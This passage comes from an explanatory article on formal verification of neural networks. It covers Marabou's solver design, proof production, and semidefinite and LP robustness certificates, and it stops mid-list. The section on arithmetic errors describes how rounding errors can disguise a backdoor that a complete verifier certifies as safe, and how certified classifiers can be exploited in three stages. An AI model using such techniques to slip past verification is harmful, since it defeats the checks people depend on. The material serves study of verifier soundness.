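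Marabou can also handle any activation function made of straight pieces. To add one, a programmer supplies four operations: a test of whether the current values satisfy the function, a list of possible repairs, a list of linear cases for splitting, and a rule for tightening bounds. For a ReLU with an input of −5 and an output of 3, the repairs are to raise the input to 3 or lower the output to 0. The 2019 version included ReLU and the maximum function.

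Reluplex tightened bounds one constraint at a time, without accounting for how the layers depend on each other. Marabou added symbolic bounds, which bound each unit with formulas in the network's inputs. If x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.25 and 0.25 in the two-input network from the first section, both ReLUs receive values between 0.25 and 1.25, so both are active. Adding the two ranges puts the output between 0.5 and 2.5. The symbolic formula is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which puts the output between 1 and 2 because x2 cancels.

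Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode splits up the input region because bounds are tighter on small regions. It first gives a query a short time limit. If time runs out, it cuts the region into parts, gives each part a longer limit and repeats the process. Separate processors can work on separate parts, but the mode can save time even on one processor. Users can also load networks saved by TensorFlow, a common machine learning library, and write their properties in Python.

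The developers tested Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with four processor cores and an hour per query. Marabou was generally faster than Planet, another complete solver, and generally slower than ReluVal, which is built around symbolic bounds. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster than ReluVal on average, and both solved every query within two hours, apart from a few on which ReluVal crashed. The developers concluded that Marabou needed more reasoning about the network as a whole.

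### Marabou 2.0

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with much more of this reasoning and a different search procedure. For each ReLU with input b and output f, a preprocessor can add a variable a = f − b with a lower bound of 0, which lets the solver express a case split entirely through bounds. An upper bound of 0 on a makes the unit active, because f then equals b, and an upper bound of 0 on f makes it inactive. In the corrected Reluplex rules, the active branch had to add the equation f = b, and every new equation means recomputing the tableau. The developers found that avoiding new equations cut the simplex solver's running time by more than half. The preprocessor also tightens bounds throughout the network, replaces ReLUs that can only be in one state with linear equations, and merges variables that must be equal.

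The search then begins. Whenever it reaches a new combination of guesses, a component called the network-level reasoner recalculates the bounds layer by layer. By default, it uses a method known as DeepPoly or CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries those lines through the layers. This method is incomplete when used alone, but here it supplies bounds to a complete search. The bounds may show that some ReLUs are always active or always inactive in that branch, or rule out the branch entirely.

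If Marabou can't rule out a branch, it looks for a counterexample in it. Reluplex's repair rules worked on one broken pair at a time. Marabou replaces them with DeepSoI, which tries to reduce the total violation, called the sum of infeasibilities, to 0. If linear constraints already keep f at or above both 0 and b, the ReLU relation holds exactly when f = b or f = 0, so the smaller of f − b and f measures how far the pair is from satisfying it.

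The earlier query, whether the two-input network's output can reach 2.2, shows how this works. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs receive 1. Setting f1 = f2 = 1.1 gives the required output and leaves each pair wrong by 0.1, a total of 0.2. Moving x2 to 1 allows f1 = 2 and f2 = 0.2, so the first pair is right and the second is wrong by 0.2. Reluplex's repairs moved this shortfall back and forth between the pairs without measuring it. The total error can't fall below 0.2 anywhere in the region.

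Finding the smallest sum is hard because each ReLU contributes the smaller of two terms. Once DeepSoI chooses one term for every ReLU, the sum is linear and a linear programming solver can minimise it. DeepSoI then changes the choices, partly at random, and minimises again. A sum of 0 gives a counterexample. If the sum stays positive, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the sum. Wu and colleagues state that the procedure converges to a satisfying assignment if there is one, and that in practice it consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure.

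Marabou also has several optional modes. It can pass the linear problems, or the whole query, to the commercial solver Gurobi. It can run the same query on several processors with different random seeds, because the search time depends partly on chance. For the curved activation functions sigmoid and tanh, it starts with straight-line bounds and refines them wherever a proposed solution does not lie on the curve.

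Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 queries from four applications of Marabou: loops in robot navigation, a traffic-sign classifier under simulated haze, patterns of active units in ACAS Xu networks, and explanations of a digit classifier's answers. Each version ran on one core with 8 gigabytes of memory and a limit of one hour per query, and neither used Gurobi. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early one.

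The gains were uneven. For one robot controller, the new version finished five proofs in 6 to 14 minutes each, all of which had timed out in the old version. Among queries that had counterexamples, the solving time for one fell from 1,763 seconds to half a second, but for another it rose from 0.2 seconds to 25.5. Because so many parts of the solver changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the speed came from DeepSoI. In a 2023 competition against solvers by other groups, Marabou was the strongest verifier running without graphics processors.

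### Loops, schedulers and wildfires

The robot queries test whether a navigation controller can trap a robot in an endless loop. A single run of the network can't show this, so the query contains k copies of the controller, one for each time step. Constraints connect each copy's decision to the robot's next state, and a final constraint makes the last state equal to the first. A SAT answer gives a loop, such as turning left, then right, then left again. An UNSAT answer rules out only loops of length k. Marabou found loops in controllers where gradient-based searches had found none, and researchers have also observed such loops on a physical robot.

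Researchers also used Marabou to check Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. They wanted to verify that users can't get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. Marabou proved this for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations in some. As with ACAS Xu, each proof covers one situation.

More recent uses of Marabou include industrial systems. Isac's tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (2026) lists applications including network congestion control and VeriFIRE, a case study on a wildfire detector.

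### When the arithmetic is wrong

The soundness argument for Reluplex assumes exact arithmetic, but the solver used floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Katz and colleagues estimated that exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. A large query can need millions of pivots, and each pivot rounds its results, so errors accumulate in the tableau.

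Katz and colleagues added a safeguard. After a certain number of pivots, the solver put its current values into the original equations and measured the total error. If the error exceeded a threshold, the solver rebuilt the tableau from the original, using a short series of pivots that led to the same set of basic variables. The rebuilt tableau had been through far fewer roundings. Katz and colleagues said this increased confidence but did not guarantee soundness. For example, rebuilding the tableau does not by itself correct a bound already derived from an inaccurate equation, and one wrong bound can rule out a real counterexample.

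In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues later built networks on which rounding errors make a verifier give wrong answers reliably, not just occasionally. They targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that represents each ReLU with a 0-or-1 variable and passes the problem to an optimisation solver.

The trick relies on one unit that adds ω, −ω and 1 on part of the input range, where ω is a huge number. The correct sum is 1. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits of precision, so if ω is 2^54, then ω + 1 rounds back to ω. A program that adds in the order ω − ω + 1 gets 1, while one that adds in the order ω + 1 − ω gets 0. As a result, the unit switches on and changes the answer when the network's creator runs it, but can stay off for every input in the solver's calculation.

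Zombori and colleagues tried 500 versions of the network with 17 values of ω each, and ran MIPVerify with three different solvers. In every case it reported that no input changed the answer, although many did. A weight of 2^54 would look suspicious, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights. With ω at 2^54, all three solvers still gave the wrong result for the disguised networks more than 92% of the time. The construction can serve as a backdoor in an image classifier. The extended network passes verification just as the original does, but behaves differently when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. Adding a very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, though Zombori and colleagues conjecture that others are possible.

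Someone who trains a network honestly won't build such a unit. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ordinary trained networks can also fail where a verifier has certified them. They trained classifiers for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs, and took 32 images from each set on which MIPVerify had certified the network. Each attack went through three stages:

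1. They dimmed the image until it was just bright enough for MIPVerify to certify it, so that a reduction of about one part in ten million would have lost the certificate.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted perturbation that brought the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels, staying within the permitted region, until rounding errors in the network's own calculation changed the answer.

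They repeated the third stage on five standard ways of running the same network. The table shows how many of the 32 images in each set yielded a misclassified input that the verifier had ruled out.

| Way of running the network | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
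| Graphics card, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd convolution (faster, less accurate) | 7 | 25 |

The total is 82 of 320 cases. Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would certify, so the total isn't an estimate of how often certificates fail on ordinary images. But they also proved that such borderline images exist for every continuous network that is robust on some input and doesn't give the same answer everywhere.

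Verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 leaves a margin for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard rejected such margins as a guarantee because nobody knows how large the margin must be for a given network. Incomplete methods have a built-in margin because their bounds are loose. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the dimmed ones, so the attack had no false certificate to exploit. But Jia and Rinard also built a network whose scores differ by only 10^−7, had CROWN certify it, and found misclassified inputs with all five ways of running it. Further layers could scale those scores up to a normal size.

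These experiments did not aim either attack at Reluplex or Marabou, but both solvers use floating-point arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports of Reluplex occasionally giving wrong results on large benchmarks. Engineers who train their own networks for a collision avoidance system are more likely to face such an accidental error than a disguised backdoor, but an authority that certifies networks submitted by strangers has to worry about both.

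### A proof that takes less trust than the solver

Anyone can catch a wrong SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network, but an UNSAT answer comes with no counterexample to test. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to write proofs of its UNSAT answers, which a separate and much simpler program can check.

The proof uses Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear constraints. If a set of linear equations has no solution within the bounds on its variables, then some weighted sum of the equations also has no solution within those bounds. A list of the weights is enough to prove UNSAT, and checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

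In the two-input network, the equations are b1 − x1 − x2 = 0, b2 − x1 + x2 = 0 and y − f1 − f2 = 0. The query is again whether y can reach 2.2. Suppose the solver splits on the first ReLU and then, if it is active, on the second. As in the corrected Reluplex rules, an active ReLU adds the equation f − b = 0 and an inactive one caps f at 0. In each branch, adding some of the equations, each with weight 1, gives a sum that must equal 0 but can't.

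| Branch | Equations added | Sum that must equal 0 | Smallest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | all five | y − 2·x1 | 2.2 − 2 = 0.2 |
| First active, second inactive | b1, y and f1 | y − f2 − x1 − x2 | 2.2 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 0.2 |
| First inactive | y only | y − f1 − f2 | 2.2 − 0 − 2 = 0.2 |

The last row uses the bound that f2 is at most 2, which doesn't follow from the linear equations alone, so the proof needs a lemma. The equation for b2 implies that b2 is at most 2, and a rule about ReLUs then gives the same limit for f2. The proof stores the lemma with the weights used to derive it and the name of the rule, and the checker accepts only rules from a list agreed in advance.

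The proof is a tree with the same shape as the solver's search. The checker confirms that the root matches the query, that each split covers both states of a ReLU, that each lemma follows from a permitted rule, and that the weights at the end of every branch produce a contradiction. The check doesn't depend on how the solver chose its splits or found the weights. The checker also never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

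Producing the weights takes little extra computation because every equation in the simplex tableau is already a weighted sum of the original ones, so the solver only has to keep track of the weights. Bound tightening is harder to record, since a run may tighten bounds many thousands of times and most of those steps aren't used in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore keep one list of weights for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound. When a bound improves, the solver updates the list so that the weights can be used to derive the new bound directly from the original ones. The storage this takes doesn't grow with the number of tightenings.

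Isac and colleagues tested the method on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of these 180 queries, which had more than 1.46 million branches to check in total. The check failed on 77 branches, and 97 of the 113 queries had no failures. The 77 branches then went to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds per branch to confirm that they had no solution. Marabou's UNSAT answers were therefore correct, even though some of its proofs were not. General-purpose solvers had done badly on whole networks in the Reluplex comparison, but cvc5 was fast here because a branch with most of the guesses already made is a small problem.

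Writing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. Isac and colleagues report that checking them took 66.5% less time than solving on average, or about a third of the solving time. These figures probably understate the extra time that proofs require, because the experiments switched off the bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs, and those methods are meant to speed up the solver. The preprocessor ran before proof production began, so the check would not catch a mistake in it.

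Marabou 2.0 can produce proofs for networks with ReLU, maximum and a few other piecewise-linear functions, but still not for sigmoid, tanh or softmax. According to Isac's tutorial of July 2026, proof mode still doesn't work with split-and-conquer, the parallel mode that divides a query among processors. A user with a hard query may thus have to choose between a faster answer and one that others can check.

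The proofs can also be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) says that their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which could be exponential in the number of units. A better encoding probably won't remove this problem in every case, because researchers don't expect every true property to have a short proof. Many proofs can still be made smaller, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses how.

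A checker is also a program and may contain mistakes. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describe a checker written in Imandra, a theorem prover that can both run a program and prove statements about it. The 2024 paper proves in Imandra that if a set of weights is valid, the verification query has no solution, even when Marabou's proof has to be translated into a slightly different form of Farkas' lemma. Readers then have to trust the theorem prover and the statement of the query instead of a large solver written for speed.

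Proofs may also make the solver faster, as Isac and colleagues expected, because the weights show which guesses caused a contradiction. In the table above, the contradiction for "first inactive" does not depend on the state of the second ReLU. If the solver had split on the second ReLU first, it would have met the same contradiction in both branches. After the first time, it could record that the first ReLU must be active and avoid repeating the work. This technique is called clause learning, and it accounts for much of the speed of SAT solvers. *PICID* (2025) uses proofs to drive clause learning in neural network verification.

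### The network that actually runs

Even a perfect proof would leave the gap that Jia and Rinard exploited in their third stage. The proof covers a network that computes with exact numbers, but the network in an aircraft or phone rounds its results, and the rounding varies with the hardware. A proof from an exact solver therefore doesn't carry over to the deployed network unless that network also computes exactly.

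Verifiers can allow for rounding error by widening every bound to cover the largest possible error, but the size of that error depends on details such as the order of additions and the method of convolution. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that certifying networks as floating-point hardware runs them was still a research topic in 2026. Jia and Rinard suggested instead restricting every weight and every unit's output to multiples of a fixed step. Every product is then a multiple of a known amount, and rounding to the nearest such multiple removes any error smaller than half that amount. Marabou can verify networks with quantised (rounded) arithmetic of this general kind, but in version 2.0 its proof mode didn't cover the rounding operation.

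The other Stanford group's semidefinite bounds are open to rounding errors at a different point. The first bound includes the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix (the largest factor by which the matrix scales a vector without turning it), multiplied by the number of rows, which is more than a thousand for a digit classifier with 500 hidden units. In exact arithmetic the bound holds for any setting of its adjustable variables, so a poor optimiser only makes it looser. But if the computed eigenvalue is too small, the bound may be too low and the certificate false. Fast iterative methods approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping them early gives a value that is too small, and the multiplication enlarges the error. Rounding can also invalidate the later, tighter bound, because its proof needs a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a numerical solver may return one with an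 eigenvalue slightly below zero. Both problems can be fixed by bounding the error in the eigenvalue and adding a matching allowance to the certificate, which makes it slightly looser. The network's own rounding needs a separate allowance.

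## A certificate trained together with the network

The machine learning group started from an attacker instead of a specification. Raghunathan and colleagues described research on adversarial examples as an arms race, in which new attacks keep defeating the latest defences. Attacks defeated defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. Their second paper noted that another defence, which transformed each image before classifying it, lasted five days before it was defeated.

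A defence can look better than it is when tested with the fast gradient sign method, an early attack that takes little computation. The attack computes the gradient of the network's error, which measures how fast the error rises as each pixel changes. It then moves every pixel by the full perturbation radius in whichever direction raises the error. This works well if the network is close to linear around the image. Training against the attack favours small gradients at the training images, and a network can achieve those by being flat at each image and steep right beside it. For example, the function 100·ReLU(x − 0.01) has gradient 0 at x = 0, so a linear estimate from that point gives no change, but at x = 0.1 the function has risen to 9. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and several published defences had it.

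Projected gradient descent handles such curves better, but training against it still minimises a lower bound, so training drifts towards the misleadingly good networks described in the first section. Exact search has no such bias, but Raghunathan and colleagues ruled it out because it was too slow. Solvers like Reluplex could then take several hours for one image, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units, and training needs an answer for every image at every step. At one hour per image, a single machine would take nearly seven years to make one pass through the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

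They therefore wanted an upper bound on the worst-case margin that was quick to compute and that gradient descent could reduce along with the ordinary training error. They found one for networks with a single hidden layer.

### From the steepest slope to a bound

Let f(x) be the margin from the first section, the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score on image x. An attack succeeds if it makes f positive. Suppose first that f is linear, a weighted sum of the pixels. The best attack moves each pixel by the radius ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each pixel adds ε times the absolute value of its weight to the margin, so the worst-case margin is exactly f(x) plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

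For a curved f, the gradient takes the place of the weights, but it changes from point to point. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient at x alone. Raghunathan and colleagues instead added up the gradient along the whole straight line from x to the perturbed image x′:

f(x′) = f(x) + ∫ ∇f(x + τ(x′ − x)) · (x′ − x) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

This is an equation and not an approximation. Every point on the line lies inside the permitted region, and no pixel of x′ − x exceeds ε in size, so

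f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · (the largest value of ‖∇f‖₁ in the region),

where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A ReLU has no gradient where its input is exactly 0, and the usual rule for differentiating nested functions can fail at such kinks. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, proved that the bound survives as long as the region is convex, as it is here.

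The two-input network of the first section gives an example, with x = (0, 0), ε = 1 and the output as the margin. The gradient is (2, 0) when both ReLUs are active, (1, 1) or (1, −1) when only one is, and (0, 0) when neither is. The largest sum of absolute values is 2 and f(0, 0) is 0, so the bound is 2, which is the true maximum. The bound can also be loose. For ReLU(x − 0.9) with x between −1 and 1, the function never exceeds 0.1, but the same calculation starting from 0 gives a bound of 1 because it uses the steepest slope for the entire distance.

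Finding the steepest point in the region is itself a hard problem, but a network with one hidden layer makes it simpler. Write W for the weights from pixels to hidden units, so that W_ji links pixel i to unit j, and v_j for the weight of unit j in the margin. The slope of the margin with respect to pixel i is then

Σ_j W_ji · v_j · s_j,

where s_j is 1 if unit j is active and 0 if it is not. The image affects the slope only through the s_j. Raghunathan and colleagues cut even this connection and let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not some image produces that combination. The same step works for any activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1. For the S-shaped sigmoid function, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, it gives a bound four times smaller.

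Ignoring the connection between each s_j and the sign of its unit's input can make the bound much looser. For example, the small network from the second section, which Katz and colleagues meant to reproduce its input, outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Exactly one of its two units is active at any nonzero x, so its slope is always 1. If s₁ and s₂ can vary independently, the slope is s₁ + s₂, which can reach 2. Chen and colleagues later kept the connection in a semidefinite method by forcing each s_j to be 0 or 1 and to match the sign of its unit's input. That makes the problem larger, because the pixels become unknowns as well.

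In return, the free version does not depend on the image. For each pair of classes, let K be the largest possible sum of absolute slopes when the s_j are free. An image is safe whenever the correct class leads every other class by more than ε·K for that pair. Checking a new image takes one run of the network and nine comparisons.

### Replacing numbers by vectors

To compute K, note that the sum of the absolute values of some numbers is the largest value obtainable by multiplying each number by a factor t_i between −1 and 1 and adding up. So K is the maximum of

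Σ_i Σ_j t_i · W_ji · v_j · s_j,

with each t_i between −1 and 1 and each s_j between 0 and 1. This is a quadratic program, a problem whose objective contains products of two unknowns. For the two-input network the objective is t₁(s₁ + s₂) + t₂(s₁ − s₂), and its maximum is 2, so letting the s_j vary freely loses nothing in this case.

The maximum always occurs with every unknown at one end of its range, which leaves 2^500 combinations of s for a network with 500 hidden units. Raghunathan and colleagues noted that this problem resembles MAXCUT, which divides the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If each point has the value 1 or −1 according to its group, MAXCUT also maximises a weighted sum of products. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but in 1995 Goemans and Williamson showed how to approximate it well with semidefinite programming, and the same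 technique gives an upper bound on the maximum here.

The technique first puts all unknowns on the same scale by writing s_j = (1 + r_j)/2, with r_j between −1 and 1. The objective for the two-input network becomes

½ · [2t₁ + t₁r₁ + t₁r₂ + t₂r₁ − t₂r₂].

The term 2t₁ also counts as a product, of t₁ and the constant 1. We now replace every unknown, and the constant, with a vector of length at most 1, and every product with a dot product. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Ordinary numbers correspond to vectors that all lie along one line. Since the vectors may point in any direction, the new problem allows every solution of the old one and more, so its maximum is at least as large.

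With numbers, the last four terms in the bracket add up to at most 2, because if r₁ and r₂ are each 1 or −1, then one of r₁ + r₂ and r₁ − r₂ is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. With vectors, the four terms can add up to as much as 2√2. They reach this maximum when t₁ is at 0 degrees, t₂ at 90, r₁ at 45 and r₂ at −45. Each term then equals cos 45°, about 0.71, including the one with the minus sign, because r₂ is at 135 degrees to t₂ and cos 135° is negative. Pointing the constant's vector along t₁ makes the first term 2. The bound is therefore ½ · (2 + 2√2) = 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

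The relaxation proves that the output never exceeds 3, which bounding the two ReLUs separately could not do, but this bound is a fifth above the true maximum. Each product in the objective pairs one of the t's with either the constant or one of the r's, and for sums of that form Grothendieck's inequality guarantees that the maximum of the vector version is at most about 1.78 times the original maximum. If the final bound is off by more than that factor, some of the error must come from the earlier steps. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) later put calculations like this one into a general framework that covers both how hard it is to compute a network's steepest slope and how closely an algorithm can approximate it.

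Two simpler upper bounds were already in use. One is the product of ε, the square root of the number of inputs, the length of v and the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The other replaces the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which ordinary training often penalises anyway. The bounds compare as follows on the two-input network.

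| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True largest output | 2 |
| Bound from the steepest slope in the region | 2 |
| Quadratic program, with free s | 2 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 |
| Spectral bound | 2.83 |
| Frobenius bound | 4 |

### Any guess gives a valid bound

Standard software solves the semidefinite problem too slowly to be used at every training step. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore used duality, a general method for turning a maximisation into a minimisation with the same answer.

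The weights of all the products form a symmetric matrix M, with one row for the constant, one for each pixel and one for each hidden unit. For MNIST images of 784 pixels and a network with 500 hidden units, M has D = 1,285 rows. The dot products form a matrix P of the same size. The diagonal entries of P are squared lengths, so they lie between 0 and 1. P is also positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Every matrix with these two properties comes from some choice of vectors. The bound on K is a quarter of the maximum, over all such P, of ⟨M, P⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries.

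Now choose any list of numbers c, one per row, and subtract it from the diagonal of M. Write λ for the largest eigenvalue of the result, or 0 if all its eigenvalues are negative. Then

⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ_j c_j P_jj ≤ D·λ + Σ_j max(c_j, 0).

The diagonal of P sums to at most D, so the first part is at most λD. The second part follows because each P_jj lies between 0 and 1. Every c gives a true bound, provided the computed eigenvalue is not too low, and the best c gives the exact maximum of the relaxation.

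The two-input network has D = 5. With every c_j at 0, the largest eigenvalue is √6, and the bound is 5·√6/4, about 3.06. If c_j is instead 2 for the constant, 2 + √2 for t₁, and √2 for each of the other three, the largest eigenvalue falls to 0. The bound is then a quarter of the sum of the c_j, (4 + 4√2)/4, which is 1 + √2 again.

Raghunathan and colleagues printed M with the constant paired with the r's, but it should be paired with the t's, as in their preceding equation. Both versions give 2.41 on the two-input network, but the printed one is not always a valid bound. For a single unit ReLU(x1 − x2) with inputs between −1 and 1, it gives 1, although the output reaches 2 at (1, −1). The error is probably only in the printed formula, since no one has reported a false certificate from later checks of their trained network.

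Every c gives a valid bound, so c can be trained like a weight. The training objective is the ordinary classification error plus, for each pair of classes, a penalty proportional to D·λ + Σ max(c_j, 0). Gradient descent updates W, v and c together. Computing the gradient of λ requires only its eigenvector, which fast iterative methods can find without computing the other eigenvectors. Ten digits make 45 pairs of classes, so Raghunathan and colleagues picked one class at random at each step and updated only the nine pairs that contained it.

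Doubling all the v_j doubles the correct class's lead, but it also doubles K, so no additional image becomes safe. Reducing the classification error requires a lead of a certain size, while the penalty keeps K small, so training has to find weights that separate the digits without steep slopes. The penalty can also differ between pairs of digits, because some pairs decided much more often than others whether an image got its certificate. Penalizing those pairs more heavily, with the penalties recalculated every 20 passes through the data, reduced both the certified error and the error under attack.

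The bound is also available throughout training without extra computation. Raghunathan and colleagues used it to track the network's certified robustness during training, and at the end it was almost as tight as the bound they got by fully solving the semidefinite programs.

### Five ways of training on digits

They trained five networks on MNIST, each with one hidden layer of 500 units. More units did not help much. One network was trained normally, one with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the weights, one with a penalty on their spectral norm, one with adversarial training against PGD, and one with the new objective. They tuned each method's hyperparameters for robustness to PGD at a radius of 0.1, so the comparison did not favour the network trained for certificates.

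The four networks without a built-in certificate required solving the semidefinite problem for each pair of classes after training. This took about 10 minutes per pair and about 8 hours per network. It only had to be done once per network because the result applies to every image, whereas Reluplex has to run a separate search for each input.

The semidefinite bound was tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all five networks, but for most of them it was still too loose to be informative. On the network with the Frobenius penalty, it was fairly close to the error PGD caused, but this was of little use because that error was large. On the adversarially trained network, PGD caused only 11% errors, but the bound was far higher.

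The network trained with the new objective misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. Its certified error was 35%, so no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can make it misclassify more than 35% of the test set. The PGD attack produced an error of 15% according to the paper's table and 16% according to its text. PGD raised the error of the two networks trained with norm penalties above 35%, more than any attack within the 0.1 limit can do to this network. This comparison is the best evidence that the semidefinite penalty provides robustness that the norm penalties, which take less computation, do not.

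The gap between 15% and 35% remains, and better classifiers existed. A four-layer convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over the image) trained by Madry and colleagues in 2017 had a worst error of 11% under known attacks, even at a radius three times as large. Raghunathan and colleagues blamed most of this difference on the size of their network, because the adversarially trained network of the same size was not much better than theirs at a radius of 0.1, with an error of 11% against 16%. This is a reasonable argument about resistance to attacks, but it doesn't explain why the certified error was so much higher than the error under attack.

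Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) later gave part of the answer in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. They ran MIPVerify, an exact solver, on the same network and the whole test set, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The rounding attacks in the previous section later defeated this verifier.

| | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any attack | 4.18% |
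| Misclassified under their PGD attack | 11.51% |
| Counterexample found by MIPVerify | 14.36% |
| Misclassified or not proved safe by MIPVerify | 30.81% |
| Misclassified or not proved safe by the semidefinite certificate | 34.77% |

MIPVerify found counterexamples for nearly 300 images on which PGD had failed, so even a strong attack left the damage understated. At the other end, the certificate was too pessimistic for at least 4% of the images, and perhaps for many more, because the solver ran out of time on about one image in six. For 372 of those, Tjeng and colleagues found, the semidefinite certificate did prove safety. Pooling the two methods would bring the certified error down to about 27%. (They counted only altered images whose pixels stay between 0 and 1, whereas the certificate covers any change of up to 0.1, so their attacker is slightly weaker.)

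The network was also unusually hard for the solver. On average, about 298 of its 500 units could switch between active and inactive within the permitted region, compared with about 55 of 400 in an adversarially trained network that Tjeng and colleagues settled completely, at under 4 seconds per image. The training objective does not reward keeping units in one state, because its bound treats every unit as free to switch.

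Steering training away from places where the upper bound is loose also has a drawback. Wang and colleagues note that training with a loose estimate of a network's steepest slope restrains the network strongly and can reduce its accuracy considerably. Such training penalizes steep slopes that no image could reach.

### Each bound on the other group's network

While Raghunathan and colleagues were working on their paper, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University were training networks against a different upper bound. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) used an LP relaxation. If the input of a ReLU can only lie between −1 and 1, its output is at least 0, at least the input, and at most the height of the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). The relaxation allows any output within these limits. For an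 input of 0, it allows any output from 0 to 0.5, although the real ReLU gives 0. If the input cannot change sign, the relaxation is exact.

Solving a linear program for each image and class would also have been too slow for training, so Wong and Kolter used duality too. Any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound, and they showed how to find a good one with a single backward pass through a slightly altered copy of the network. Unlike the semidefinite bound, theirs has to be recomputed for each image.

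They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and gave it to Raghunathan and colleagues, who computed both bounds for both networks at a radius of 0.1.

| Network trained to minimise | PGD error | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, LP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| the LP bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound works on the network trained for it but certifies few images on the other. Both methods are sound, so an image that either one certifies is safe, and the other's failure to certify it is a false alarm. On Wong and Kolter's network, the LP bound certifies at least 74% of the test images and the semidefinite bound certifies 7%, so the semidefinite bound raises false alarms on at least two thirds of the images. On the network trained with the semidefinite bound, the LP bound does so on at least 64%. A high certified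 error is therefore not evidence that a network is vulnerable, unless there is separate evidence that the bound is tight on that network.

Raghunathan and colleagues later explained the pattern by when each bound is tight. The LP bound loses accuracy at every unit that can switch. On a typical image, only 20% of the units can switch in the network trained with the LP bound, compared with 75% in the one trained with the semidefinite bound. The semidefinite bound loses accuracy if the slope is steep for any input, including combinations of pixels that look nothing like a digit. Wong and Kolter's training considered only the neighbourhoods of the training images, so nothing in it kept slopes small elsewhere.

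Neither bound is tighter than the other in theory, and both groups suggested combining them. Wong and Kolter reported that on small networks their method had a lower certified error than the semidefinite one but made more mistakes on unaltered images.

Raghunathan and colleagues drew a hopeful lesson from a comparison with ordinary programming. Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide the interesting properties of every program, but programmers still write programs that they can prove correct, because they write them with the proof in mind. Similarly, one might train networks so that a proof exists, even if proving properties of arbitrary networks stays out of reach.

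The construction was limited to networks with one hidden layer, and training could not remove that limit. With two hidden layers, the slope contains products of one layer's s values with the other's. Multiplying these by the t's gives products of three unknowns, so the problem is no longer quadratic. Chen and colleagues later handled such products with larger semidefinite programs, but on networks much smaller than a digit classifier, with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units in their main examples.

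Wong and Kolter's method had no such limit. With a four-layer convolutional network on the same digits and at the same radius, they reached a certified error of 5.8% and an error of 1.8% on unaltered images. Training took about five hours on one graphics card, at least a hundred times longer than ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues wrote in their first paper that they were already extending their approach to deeper networks, and the relaxation they published later that year does not use the gradient.

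## A tighter semidefinite bound for networks trained by others

The second relaxation from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang works for any number of layers and gives useful answers even for networks trained in other ways. It describes each ReLU directly instead of bounding the network's slope, but a solver has to run again for every image.

### A ReLU as three constraints

For two numbers x and z, the equation z = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

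- z ≥ 0,
- z ≥ x, and
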